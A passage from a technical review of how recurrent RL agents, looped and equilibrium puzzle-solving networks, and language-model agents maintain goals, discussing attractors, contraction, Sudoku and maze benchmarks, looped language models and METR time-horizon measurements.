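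Earlier results with frozen networks were mixed. Wang, He and Jin cite 2019 work in which agents with frozen LSTMs learned to time intervals. They also cite 2023 work by Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues, in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed one evidence-accumulation task and two counting tasks. Counting may be hard for a frozen memory because every event should have equal weight, while a fading memory gives more weight to recent events. If an event's weight shrinks by a factor of 0.95 at each step, an event from 20 steps ago has only 36% of the weight of a new one. The 2026 experiments don't settle this, because the team left out POPGym's counting task due to software bugs, and all four agents scored only 0.26 to 0.31 on the image version.

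### Recall without several stable states

The LRU's success in MemoryChain is important for the argument about attractors because an LRU cannot have two separate stable states. Its design keeps the size of every factor in Λ below 1. If two copies start in different states and receive the same inputs, the inputs cancel when one state is subtracted from the other:

hₐ(t) − h_b(t) = Λᵗ (hₐ(0) − h_b(0)).

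The difference therefore shrinks at least as fast as ρᵗ, where ρ is the size of the largest factor, so the LRU is a contracting system. Researchers who work with reservoirs, such as the one in Nakamura and Katori's agent, call this forgetting of the starting state the echo state property. In Ceni and colleagues' terms, a network with this property has an echo index of one.

The trace of a cue also fades in such a network, but it can fade slowly. With a factor of 0.99, the network keeps 7.6% of the trace after 256 steps and 0.6% after 512. MemoryChain adds no noise during the delay, so the trained layers after the LRU can amplify even a faint trace.

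The restriction on Λ still holds after training, so the trained LRU also contracts. It recalled the cue perfectly over 512 steps, which shows that an agent can remember a cue for hundreds of steps without having several stable states. The GRU, which can have several stable states, remembered the cue for only a quarter as long. The LRU's result is also consistent with the proof by Zhao and colleagues that linear memories can hold the information needed for good decisions in some partially observable worlds.

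Wang, He and Jin show that a frozen GRU may lack the echo state property. In their example, the gates are fixed at one half and one number in the state follows

w(t+1) = ½ w(t) + ½ tanh(2w(t)).

This has the same three fixed points as the earlier two-state unit, but this part of the example receives no input, so it could not store a cue. Lambrechts and colleagues also found that most standard recurrent networks have only one stable state before training, when their weights are random. The frozen GRUs probably relied on fading memory as well, but nobody counted their stable states.

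A network can therefore learn a long-memory task by gaining stable states during training, as Lambrechts and colleagues' networks did, or with a trained readout of a fading memory, as the frozen LRU did.

### Recurrent networks against transformers

Recurrent networks still do well in reinforcement learning, although transformers are the standard choice for language. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) compared types of memory on five Atari games, giving each the last 160 observations. The LSTM scored best. A transformer did marginally worse and took longer to run, as did Mamba, a state-space model related to the LRU.

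Adding an LSTM to a strong non-recurrent agent raised its overall score on the full Atari benchmark by 35.6%. The LSTM received its input from a separate image-recognition network, which may have contributed to the gain, but the agent also improved when the LSTM received shrunken images instead.

The GRU also did best in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), which tested agents on new tasks without further training. Replacing the GRU with a transformer or a state-space model lowered performance in every case, although all the memories had states of the same size. Training collapsed when both halves of the agent used one of the alternatives. The GRU had also come first in POPGym's 2023 comparison of memories.

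Work by Ni and colleagues that same year offered a partial explanation. An agent that learns from reward has to remember early observations and also work out which earlier action earned a later reward, a task called credit assignment. Ni and colleagues found that transformers helped agents with memory but not with credit assignment.

A transformer's failure may have little to do with memory. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on ordinary T-shaped mazes with corridors of five or ten steps. It chose correctly only about half the time, even though the whole episode fitted into its memory. They suspect that the transformer trains poorly when rewards are rare. Another group's transformer, trained with a different learning method, never failed in a 128-step corridor.

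Reward also mixes up two effects of adding a memory. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, by Wang, He and colleagues (2025), separates them by giving every game a twin in which nothing is hidden. "Memory bias" is the change in reward when an agent gains a memory in the fully visible game, where it doesn't need one. The "observability gap" is the reward that the agent with memory loses when the game hides information. So

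reward with hidden information = reward without memory in the visible game + bias − gap.

Agents with two of the seven memories tested, Gated DeltaNet and MinGRU, earned almost the same reward in games with hidden information (0.469 and 0.471). Gated DeltaNet recovered hidden information better, with a gap 0.090 smaller than MinGRU's, but it hurt agents more in games that didn't need memory, with a bias 0.091 worse. Ranking the memories by reward would have missed both differences. All seven memories had a negative bias, so each made agents worse at games that didn't need memory.

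Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, found that in simulated robot tasks, recurrent agents that had some information hidden from them often beat memoryless agents that saw everything. These tasks may need very little memory, because an agent can estimate a hidden velocity from its last few positions. Good scores on them are therefore weak evidence that an agent could maintain a goal.

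### Replacing an old goal

To test whether agents can replace an old goal, Shchendrigin and colleagues built the Endless T-Maze, a chain of up to ten corridors. Each corridor begins with a new cue that makes the previous one useless. With ten corridors of random length, up to ten steps, the LSTM succeeded in every trial, the transformer succeeded in 1%, and an agent with memory traces that fade at set rates never succeeded. The agent with fading memory did succeed in every trial when all corridors were five steps long, so it could replace a cue but failed when the timing was unpredictable.

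Gates seem to explain the LSTM's success. A recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few settings. A GRU succeeded in more, but it generalized less well than the LSTM to corridor lengths it hadn't trained on. A gate can keep the stored cue unchanged along the corridor and clear it when the next cue arrives. This lets an agent keep a goal and later replace it, and it doesn't require attractors. A gate that only preserves the current value doesn't pull it back after a disturbance, as an attractor would. The corridors are also so short that a leaky unit that keeps 95% of its value at each step would still have 60% of the cue at the junction.

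The team's other task, Color-Cubes, was harder. The agent has to fetch a cube of a given colour, then one of another colour, while the remaining cubes sometimes jump to new places. It sees the colours only at certain moments. With three cubes and three targets in a row, every agent failed every trial, so the results don't show which kind of memory suits the task.

An agent can also keep its full history and find the latest goal in it. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, compared this with a recurrent summary. Their agent is a transformer that sees up to 32 recent steps and a short summary of everything before them. Every 32 steps, it writes a new summary from the old one and those steps, then clears the steps. This makes the agent recurrent over time, because each summary depends on the one before it.

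In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and a door. Its weights don't change, so it can get faster only by remembering where the key and door are. In runs of 500 steps, the length used in training, the agent with summaries reached the door 29.1 times, a GRU 29.6 times and a transformer with the full history 27.4 times. These differences are too small to rank the agents. The team then let the agents continue for 4,000 steps in the same room. Over the last 500 steps, the agent with summaries reached the door 46.0 times, the GRU 40.6 times and the full-history transformer 28.2 times. The transformer may have fallen behind because it was handling much longer histories than it had trained on.

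All the agents had trouble when the room changed every 500 steps. The agent with summaries reached the door 9.4 times per new room, the GRU 1.6 times and the full-history transformer 0.8 times. Even the agent with summaries recovered in only about a third of the new rooms.

The team also altered the memory directly, which most of these comparisons do not do. When they replaced an agent's summary with one from a different room, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in that other room, so the summary influences where the agent goes. The experiment doesn't show whether the summary is an attractor, because the team did not change it slightly and check whether it returned to its earlier state.

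The way the agent updated its summary did affect its stability. In a version that added each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it, the summaries drifted in one direction and grew tens of times larger. In a task where the maze changed every 1,000 steps, this version reached only 0.4 goals per 500 steps by the fourth maze, compared with 23.0 for the version that replaced its summary. Replacing the summary keeps it within fixed limits, but that doesn't mean it returns to the same state after a disturbance.

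### Resisting distraction

POPGym Arcade reports that trained agents are vulnerable to irrelevant inputs, the kind of disturbance against which attractors should help most. Adding noise to a single past image in recorded games changed the choices that an agent with an LRU preferred long afterwards. The contraction formula helps explain this result. A disturbance to one number in an LRU's state fades at exactly the same rate as a cue stored there, so the LRU can't discard the disturbance quickly and keep the cue. An attractor could do both if the disturbance were small.

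Two POPGym tasks come close to testing whether this matters for performance. In RepeatFirst, the agent must keep reporting the first item it saw while new ones arrive. In RepeatPrevious, it must report the item from a set number of steps ago. Wang, He and Jin's trained GRU scored 0.66 on the medium version of RepeatFirst, while their trained LRU scored −0.50. On RepeatPrevious, the LRU scored 1.00 and the GRU scored −0.39. We would expect these results if gates protect an old item from newer ones, though the GRU's scores on RepeatFirst varied widely between runs.

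Protection of this kind may not require several stable states. A frozen echo state network, a type usually designed to forget its starting state, scored 0.67 on the same version of RepeatFirst. On the hard version it scored 0.22, while the GRUs and LRUs all scored around −0.5 or worse. The agents also received their own previous action as an input. The right answer in RepeatFirst never changes, so an agent could keep it by repeating its last action. A cleaner test would add random inputs during the delay in MemoryChain, where the agent receives no such reminder, and measure whether the LRU still remembers longer than the GRU as the noise increases.

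## Reasoning models built to settle on an answer

Recurrent agents in mazes and games carry their state from one observation to the next. Other networks apply the same layers repeatedly to one unchanging problem, such as a Sudoku grid. The Sokoban agent improved its plans when given extra computing time, but nobody designed it to settle into a stable state. Several recent puzzle solvers have settling built into their training or their stopping rule, so they are a more direct test of whether stable states help an artificial system find an answer.

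### From equilibrium models to small puzzle solvers

Write x for the problem and z(k) for the network's state after k passes. Each pass computes

z(k+1) = f(z(k); x),

and a final layer turns the last state into an answer. The residual,

r(k) = |f(z(k); x) − z(k)|,

is the distance that one more pass would move the state. It is zero at a fixed point but, like Sussillo and Barak's measure of speed, it can also be small where the state is only moving slowly. A small residual doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

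Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models in 2019. Such a model doesn't run a set number of passes. It uses an equation solver to find a state z* for which z* = f(z*; x), and reads the answer from that state. The fixed point also makes training cheaper. To learn how a weight θ affects the result, the usual method works backward through every pass and has to store them all. At a fixed point, calculus gives the total effect directly:

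dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state and I is the identity matrix. In one dimension with J = 0.5, a change in θ that moves the state by 1 on the first pass adds 0.5 on the second, 0.25 on the third and so on, which comes to 2, or 1/(1 − 0.5). Many later models keep only the first term of this sum. This "one-step" approximation is good if J is small, but if J is 0.9 the true effect is ten times larger.

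In 2025 a team led by Guan Wang used the one-step approximation to train the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights and two coupled states, one updated more often than the other. Its best-known test is Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles in which every cell must be right for a puzzle to count as solved. After training on 1,000 puzzles, each rewritten in many equivalent forms, HRM solved 55.0% of new ones. Later that year Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM's reported scores range from 74.7% to 87.4%, depending on the version. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) points out that TRM's score fell from 87.4% to 56.5% when its designer trained it with the one-step approximation. Much of TRM's advantage over HRM may therefore come from more accurate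 training.

### Settling more often on the right answer

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, propose that such networks solve new puzzles when their attractors correspond to correct solutions. To encourage this, they modified a TRM-style network by starting each training run from a random state and adding a little noise at every pass. The random starts expose more of the state space to training, and the noise can move the state out of a poor region before it settles there.

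The resulting Equilibrium Reasoner (EqR) solved 99.8% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 84.8% for the TRM-style network, 55.0% for HRM and 2.6% for a 64-layer feedforward network. On large mazes with a single correct route, EqR scored 93.0%, the TRM-style network 44.9% and the feedforward network zero.

EqR's best scores depend on a lot of extra computation. One iteration of EqR runs through 42 layers, and training used at most 16 iterations. With 16 iterations at test time, EqR solved 86.4% of the Sudokus, barely more than the network it was based on. It solved 93.0% with 64 iterations, and it reached 99.8% with 128 separate runs of 64 iterations each. The new training methods made a bigger difference in the mazes, where they raised the score at 16 iterations from 44.9% to 82.2%.

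The network kept improving when run far beyond its training length. On a smaller set of Sudokus, accuracy rose from 84.3% after 16 iterations to 96.1% after 1,024, the equivalent of more than 40,000 layers. When the network could stop on its own, it used only 59 iterations on average and still solved 95.3%. Across these settings, accuracy rose as the residual fell.

Repeated runs help because a network can settle on a spurious attractor, a stable state that corresponds to a wrong answer. More passes won't move it out of that state, but a new random start may lead to the right answer. If only 5% of starts do, the chance that at least one of 128 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. This still requires a way to pick out the right run. Huang and colleagues chose the one with the smallest residual over its last few iterations. For the TRM-style network, this could be worse than a majority vote,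 because runs that reach spurious attractors also have small residuals. The residual became a better guide once training included random starts and noise.

Huang and colleagues use the word "attractor" loosely, to include small sets of states among which the network keeps moving. They note that TRM's designer considered strict convergence to a fixed point too strong a claim. They found that settling and correctness go together after suitable training, but they did not establish that each correct answer is a stable fixed point.

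### What the feedforward comparison proves

The gap between 2.6% and 99.8% looks like strong evidence that reasoning needs a loop. Huang and colleagues also built the loop up in stages, which shows where the gap comes from:

| Network | Trainable weights | Layers run per puzzle | Training puzzles solved | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 different layers | 105.6 million | 42 | 93.8% | 2.6% |
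| 2 layers repeated 21 times | 5.03 million | 42 | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| The same, with 16 times the depth and training along the way | 5.03 million | 672 | 94.9% | 74.7% |
| With two coupled states added | 5.03 million | 672 | 99.3% | 76.5% |
| With learned stopping during training | 5.03 million | 672 | 82.2% | 84.8% |

The feedforward network learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles but had trouble applying what it had learned to new ones. The second network runs through just as many layers, and if we unfold its loop, it is also a feedforward network, with 21 pairs of layers that share the same weights. The rise from 2.6% to 32.6% therefore comes from sharing weights. Sharing leaves the network less room to memorise and forces it to use the same rule at every stage, which suits a puzzle whose constraints never change.

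The next rise, to 74.7%, came from much greater depth and a training method that corrects the network partway through. Huang and colleagues have no feedforward result at a similar depth because their 256-layer network ran out of memory. They also didn't test whether a feedforward network would catch up if trained on many more puzzles. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) cites earlier work on synthetic reasoning tasks in which a looped transformer nearly matched an unlooped one of the same depth. It also reports that looped language models reason well but predict text less well than ordinary ones given equal computation. The review concludes that looping is worthwhile when a model learns it with a lot of data and computation.

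Sharing weights can also change the method a network learns. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on problems like the one with the shuffled cups, asking for the result after every shuffle. Ordinary transformers learned to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that 32 shuffles would take about five rounds. Looped transformers worked through the list from the beginning. In one group, trained with as many passes as shuffles, each pass solved one more position. On lists of 32 shuffles, these models got 51% of positions right after 16 passes and 99% after 32.

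The Sudoku comparison is therefore good evidence that repeating the same layers helps a small network learn a general method from few examples. It is much weaker evidence on whether a feedforward network could carry out that method given suitable weights.

### Wrong answers that are stable

HRM's one-step training assumes that the state stops changing once the answer is correct. Ren and Liu (2026) tested this in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* by giving HRM nearly complete puzzles. On hard puzzles, HRM kept the correct answer once it had found it. On puzzles with only one row or even one cell missing, it often found the answer and then lost it, remaining stable only about 75% of the time. It sometimes failed to fill in a single missing cell. HRM had been trained only on very hard puzzles, so its training had included few states close to a solution. Adding easier puzzles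 to the training data removed these failures and raised its score on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Ren and Liu found that HRM's error on individual puzzles dropped quickly at first, stayed level for many passes and then often fell to zero in a single step. Averaging over many puzzles makes this look like steady refinement, because the average error falls smoothly from pass to pass. In some failed runs, the model's state wandered or oscillated. In others, it settled on a fixed point that corresponded to a wrong grid.

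Ren and Liu mapped the area around one such wrong state and the correct one by starting HRM from many points on a plane through both. A clear boundary divided the plane. From points on the correct state's side, HRM reached the answer in one or two steps. From points on the other side, it went to the wrong state and stayed there for many steps or permanently. The wrong grid had few repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. The number of repeats rose slightly on the way to the correct state before falling to zero, so small improvements would not lead from one to the other.

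They conclude that HRM keeps the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one nearest its starting state, and that this is closer to guessing than to reasoning. But some runs linger near a wrong answer for several passes and then jump to the right one. HRM's update rule has no randomness, so a state inside the basin of a stable fixed point can never leave. In these runs, the state was probably passing a saddle or a ghost, or was just outside the wrong answer's basin.

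If HRM guesses, giving it more guesses should improve its score. Ren and Liu gave it nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, which HRM treats as different problems, and took a majority vote among the runs that stopped. This raised its score from 55.0% to 73.2%. The score reached 96.9% when they combined relabelling with the easier training puzzles and ten versions of the network saved at different points in training.

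*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs that wrong attractors exist in small networks trained on 4×4 Sudokus. In 51 selected cases, the proofs also show how to remove them. As the network mixes more of the puzzle into its state, the wrong attractor moves toward an unstable fixed point, and the two meet and vanish. This is also how a strong constant input removes one of the stable states of the two-state unit described earlier. The proofs don't guarantee that the network will then find the right answer, and because the cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate how common wrong attractors are.

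Other designs try to make wrong attractors rarer or easier to detect. In *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026), each update moves downhill on a learned energy, as in Hopfield's networks, and training encourages the energy to be flat at correct answers. The network in *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) repeatedly updates its predicted answer directly, but it still settles on a stable, wrong grid in a few Sudokus. A program could check such a grid against the rules without knowing the solution, and restart the network if the grid broke a rule.

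A puzzle with one solution doesn't need several attractors. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that its network has a single attractor for each puzzle if the input acts on the state strongly enough. Restarts are then useless, because every run ends in the same place. De Geeter and colleagues' point about single stable states implies that the loop is then only a compact way to compute an ordinary function of the puzzle.

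### A loop that training makes unnecessary

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad designed Attractor Models to refine a good first guess. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, produces an initial answer y(0). A smaller network g, the attractor module, then refines it:

y(t+1) = g(y(t), y(0)).

A solver looks for the fixed point and stops when further changes are small. The first guess and the refined answer have the same format, so the output stage can read either as a prediction.

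The puzzle version has no separate backbone. It starts from a learned state, and each round of solving begins where the previous one ended. With 27 million weights, it solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and found the expected route in 93.1% of the Maze-Hard puzzles, while a TRM of the same size scored zero on both. With 7 million weights, it scored only 54.3% and 46.7%, while TRM scored 74.7% and 85.3%. Solving explicitly for a fixed point therefore seems to help larger networks train, but it isn't better at every size.

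As a language model with 770 million weights, the Attractor Model had a perplexity of 12.09 on new text, compared with 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. During training, the backbone's first guess moved closer to the fixed point. By the end, the models did best after a single refinement step and almost as well with none. Without its loop, the 140-million-weight model matched or beat Parcae, a looped language model of the same size, which ran eight loops.

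Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this "equilibrium internalization". Training rewards the fixed point, which depends partly on the backbone, so it also adjusts the backbone to produce a guess close to that point. The backbone gradually learns to produce the loop's answers by itself, much as the chess network Leela learned from a search program.

For text prediction, then, a feedforward network can replace the loop with little drop in performance. The loop was useful because training with it found better weights than ordinary training did. But that doesn't make it necessary for training, since another method might find equally good weights.

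This result may not extend to problems that take many successive steps. The tests measured how well the models predicted text and performed on standard language benchmarks. The depth limits discussed earlier suggest that a backbone with a fixed number of layers could not take over arbitrarily long calculations from the loop. The team also did not show that the loop could be removed from the puzzle version, which has no backbone. EqR's accuracy on hard Sudokus was still rising after hundreds of iterations.

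Some puzzles need less recursion. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined a trained TRM on puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The network solved 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% at the end, and running it for longer than in training made no difference. Once trained, it behaved much like a single-pass network, although recursion may have helped it learn.

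### Language models with repeated layers

Many looped language models settle even though their designers did not train them to find a fixed point. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four of them in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In three of the models (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with loops added later), the state soon stopped changing from one loop to the next for the great majority of words.

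Within each loop, however, the state kept moving. A loop contains several different layers, and the output of each settles at its own fixed point. Suppose the first of two layers computes x/2 + 3 and the second halves the result. If the state enters the first layer at 2, it leaves at 4, and the second layer brings it back to 2. The state then alternates between 2 and 4 forever, and it approaches the same cycle from any other starting value. A state that cycles this way is at a fixed point if we look at it once per loop.

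The fourth model, Ouro, never settled. Its layers still behaved regularly up to the number of loops used in training, but beyond that their behaviour drifted and performance suffered, whereas Huginn's performance stayed level or improved. To isolate the effect of stability, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number set how much of the old state carried over to the next loop. The model's predictions stayed consistent far beyond the training length when this number was 0.25, but when it was 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

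Yang and colleagues tried to correct the same problem in Ouro. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy peaked and then fell by 20.47% after eight loops. They trained it to have stable fixed points by penalising large eigenvalues of J, which reduced the fall to 8.26% and raised the peak by 4.01%. But in their experiments on addition, some networks' states settled while their answers got worse, so stability doesn't guarantee that a model settles on a good answer.

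Blayney and colleagues also found that each loop tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary feedforward model. Early layers mix information between words, and later ones refine the prediction of the next word. In Ouro, the first layers of each new loop partly undo the previous loop's prediction. The researchers leave open whether stable behaviour helps or restricts reasoning.

A settled state reveals little about how the network found its answer. In the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, skipping one loop near the end never changed a correct answer, because the calculation had already finished. Zhang and colleagues argue that experimenters should look at the early loops, where the calculation takes place. Some of their models became less accurate when they ran for too long. One group got 97% of positions right after 16 loops but only 78% after 48.

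### Oscillations on the way to an answer

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses settling as a stopping rule. Its network, FPRM, repeats a single block, without HRM's two coupled states, and stops when its residual falls below a threshold, so harder puzzles get more passes. Making each pass contract can guarantee that the network settles, but too much contraction limits what it can compute. FPRM therefore learns the strength of the contraction during training, and as a result its state oscillates around a fixed point on some puzzles.

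Movahedi and colleagues calm these oscillations by moving only part of the way at each pass:

z(k+1) = ηf(z(k); x) + (1 − η)z(k).

Suppose each pass multiplies a displacement from the fixed point by −1.1, so the state jumps from one side to the other, a little further each time. With damping at η = 0.5, the multiplier becomes 0.5 × (−1.1) + 0.5, or −0.05, and the displacement almost vanishes in one pass. Damping doesn't move the fixed point. If the multiplier were +1.1, no amount of damping would help, because the state would be moving steadily away from the fixed point.

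*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) found that such oscillations can be part of the calculation. FPRM's state tends to flip from side to side, while HRM's spirals slowly inward. Close to the answer, though, this motion mainly causes delay. If each pass multiplies the oscillation by −0.98, it takes 342 passes to shrink to a thousandth of its size, compared with 66 if the factor is −0.9. Removing the oscillating part of the state near a solution made the networks settle sooner, by about as much as Park and Rusch's theory predicted.

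They then halved FPRM's side-to-side motion, starting early, before its answer had stabilised. Its final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing a comparable amount of movement in another direction lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which could have been chance, and halving the side-to-side motion after the answer had stabilised had no effect. The difference between early and late suppression suggests that a network may need to keep moving to find the state where it should settle.

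Park and Rusch designed another network, QRR, that represents each cell of the puzzle as a list of complex numbers, which can be pictured as arrows on a plane. Turning all of a cell's arrows by the same angle doesn't change the output. The arrows can keep turning this way indefinitely, so QRR stops when nothing else is changing. It solved 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 91.5% for the released version of FPRM, and typically stopped after 27 steps, compared with 122. QRR failed to stop within the time limit in 2% of puzzles, but when it did stop, its answer was wrong in 0.1%, compared with 8.9% for FPRM.

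If a network settles in this way, its attractor is a set of states that all give the same answer. This fits the broad definition of an attractor, even though the network's state may never stop changing. The scores warrant caution because results for a rival's network depend heavily on how a team trains it. Park and Rusch got 51.9% from HRM, while Huang and colleagues reported 0.3% for it on mazes built to the same design.

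### Fixed puzzles and changing goals

The maze tasks come closest to goal pursuit because the network has to connect a start to a destination. But it marks the whole route at once and never has to follow it. The maze doesn't change while the network is working, and the destination stays visible throughout. As with the spacetime attractor, finding a good plan is different from maintaining a goal while acting on it.

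Each of these attractors is stable under a particular input x, such as a puzzle, and most of the successful designs supply that input again at every pass. When Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad supplied the backbone's guess only at the start, 12.4% of words settled, compared with 99.7% when they supplied it at every step. Blayney and colleagues found that none of their untrained looped models was stable without repeated input. By Khona and Fiete's criterion, attractors that depend on repeated input don't store information.

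Some tasks are inherently unsuited to settling. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) trains networks to simulate a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at every step according to a fixed rule. If each pass is supposed to produce the next grid, a network that reaches a fixed point stops simulating the automaton. FPRM's method of keeping the state within bounds still helped here, and networks that used it stayed accurate for 60 steps. Similarly, an agent that tracks a changing world has to keep updating some of its state even if its goal stays the same.

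A simple experiment would make the puzzle solvers' task more like an agent's. After a network had settled on a route, the experimenter could move the destination without resetting the network's state, then check whether it found the new route or stayed near the old one. Ren and Liu's results suggest that HRM might get stuck near the old route, because its final answer depends so much on its starting state. A random restart solves that problem in a puzzle and takes only extra computing time, but it would erase the goal of an agent whose instruction is no longer in view.

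## How language-model agents keep a goal

A language-model agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as running code or opening a file, and adds the results to the text the model reads. That text usually includes the agent's instruction, and the model reads it before writing each new word, so the goal doesn't have to persist as activity inside the network from one step to the next.

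### A goal that stays in the text

A transformer uses attention to read earlier text. For each word, it computes a key, a list of numbers that indicates what kind of information is there, and a value, which carries the information itself. It stores both in a cache. When it processes a later word, it computes a query q and compares it with every stored key. The weight on position i is

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

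where d is the number of entries in each key. The model then passes on the weighted sum of the values. Many attention heads in every layer do this separately. Beckmann and Butlin calculate in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, has 64,000 such links to just 100 earlier positions, and each link carries 128 numbers.

Once the model has stored an instruction's keys and values, they stay the same, even after 100,000 words, whereas the leaky unit described earlier keeps only about 0.6% of its signal after 100 steps. But in a long text, the instruction that states the goal can lose its share of attention. Suppose its key matches the query with a score of 10 and every other key scores 0. The instruction gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 other positions, but only 18% among 100,000. If the query matches it better, with a score of 15, the 18% rises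 to 97%.

The cache saves computing time, but the text and the model's weights determine everything in it. Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually processes the transcript again, which rebuilds the cache almost exactly. If a different model takes over, it computes its own keys and values from the same words. It may not recover a plan that the first model had not written down, such as a rhyme chosen in advance, but it can still read the instruction.

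Written reasoning persists in the same way. If an agent writes down where it thinks a bug is, it can reread that conclusion hundreds of steps later. If a task produces more text than the model can read at once, the agent can write notes or a summary and continue from those, but the goal then lasts only if they include it.

### How long a task these agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

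The longest measured horizon was about five hours at the start of 2026. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

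The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human completion times. But a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

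Agents typically work several times faster than people, so an agent with a one-week horizon need not have held a goal for a week. But METR doesn't count a collection of independent short jobs as a long task. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that succeeds at this has kept its goal, and much of what it has learned, over many steps.

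These results are the strongest evidence that an agent can pursue a goal for a long time without a hidden state that settles. They support this only if the models have no such state, which can't be confirmed because the leading companies don't publish their full designs. If one of those models repeated its layers like the looped language models discussed earlier, part of its state might settle within a step. But the instruction would still be available as text, so the agent would not need the settled state to remember it.

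The agents' weaknesses don't look like a failure to remember goals either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. In such work, the goal is written down, but the agent has no automatic way to check whether it has succeeded.

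### Has the loop only moved outside the network?

Language-model agents have a feedback loop that runs through the transcript instead of through the network's layers. Their success is therefore no evidence that an agent can carry out long tasks without feedback.

An agent's transcript counts against the claim that the feedback must produce stable states, because it grows with every word and so never reaches a fixed point. The transcript doesn't correct errors either. If the model writes a false statement, that statement stays in the text as reliably as the instruction does, and if the agent later writes a correction, both remain. In this respect a transcript resembles the exact linear filter discussed earlier, which keeps whatever enters it.

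The hardware that runs a language model may contain attractors, because computers store text in electronic memory cells, and a common type of cell is a circuit with two stable states, much like the two-state unit. But these cells hold every stored number in the same way, whether it belongs to the goal, a distraction or the weights of a feedforward network. The neuroscientists claim that the network that represents the goal also stabilises it, which a transformer doesn't need to do.

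Not every reasoning step a model writes contributes to the result. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* cites work by Cox and colleagues, who could often read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. In those cases the model had apparently chosen its answer in a single pass. The proofs about circuit depth imply that a single pass can't solve every problem, but it may be enough for many of an agent's individual decisions.

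### What a model encodes about its goal

The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues, in which GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a useless key, shows what a model represents while its goal is in view. The team compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, ranging from no obstacles to a full maze. The agent chose well on easy grids and less well on larger, more cluttered ones. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the agent responded to the layout and the goal, not to incidental features of particular grids.

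The useless key attracted the agent more strongly when it lay on one of two equally short routes. The agent collected it in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

Probes recovered a blurred map from the model's activity before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network used as a probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The probes located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but did poorly on walls. The blurring may explain some of the agent's errors, since on average 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Some of those moves must fit the decoded map by chance, because there are only four possible moves.

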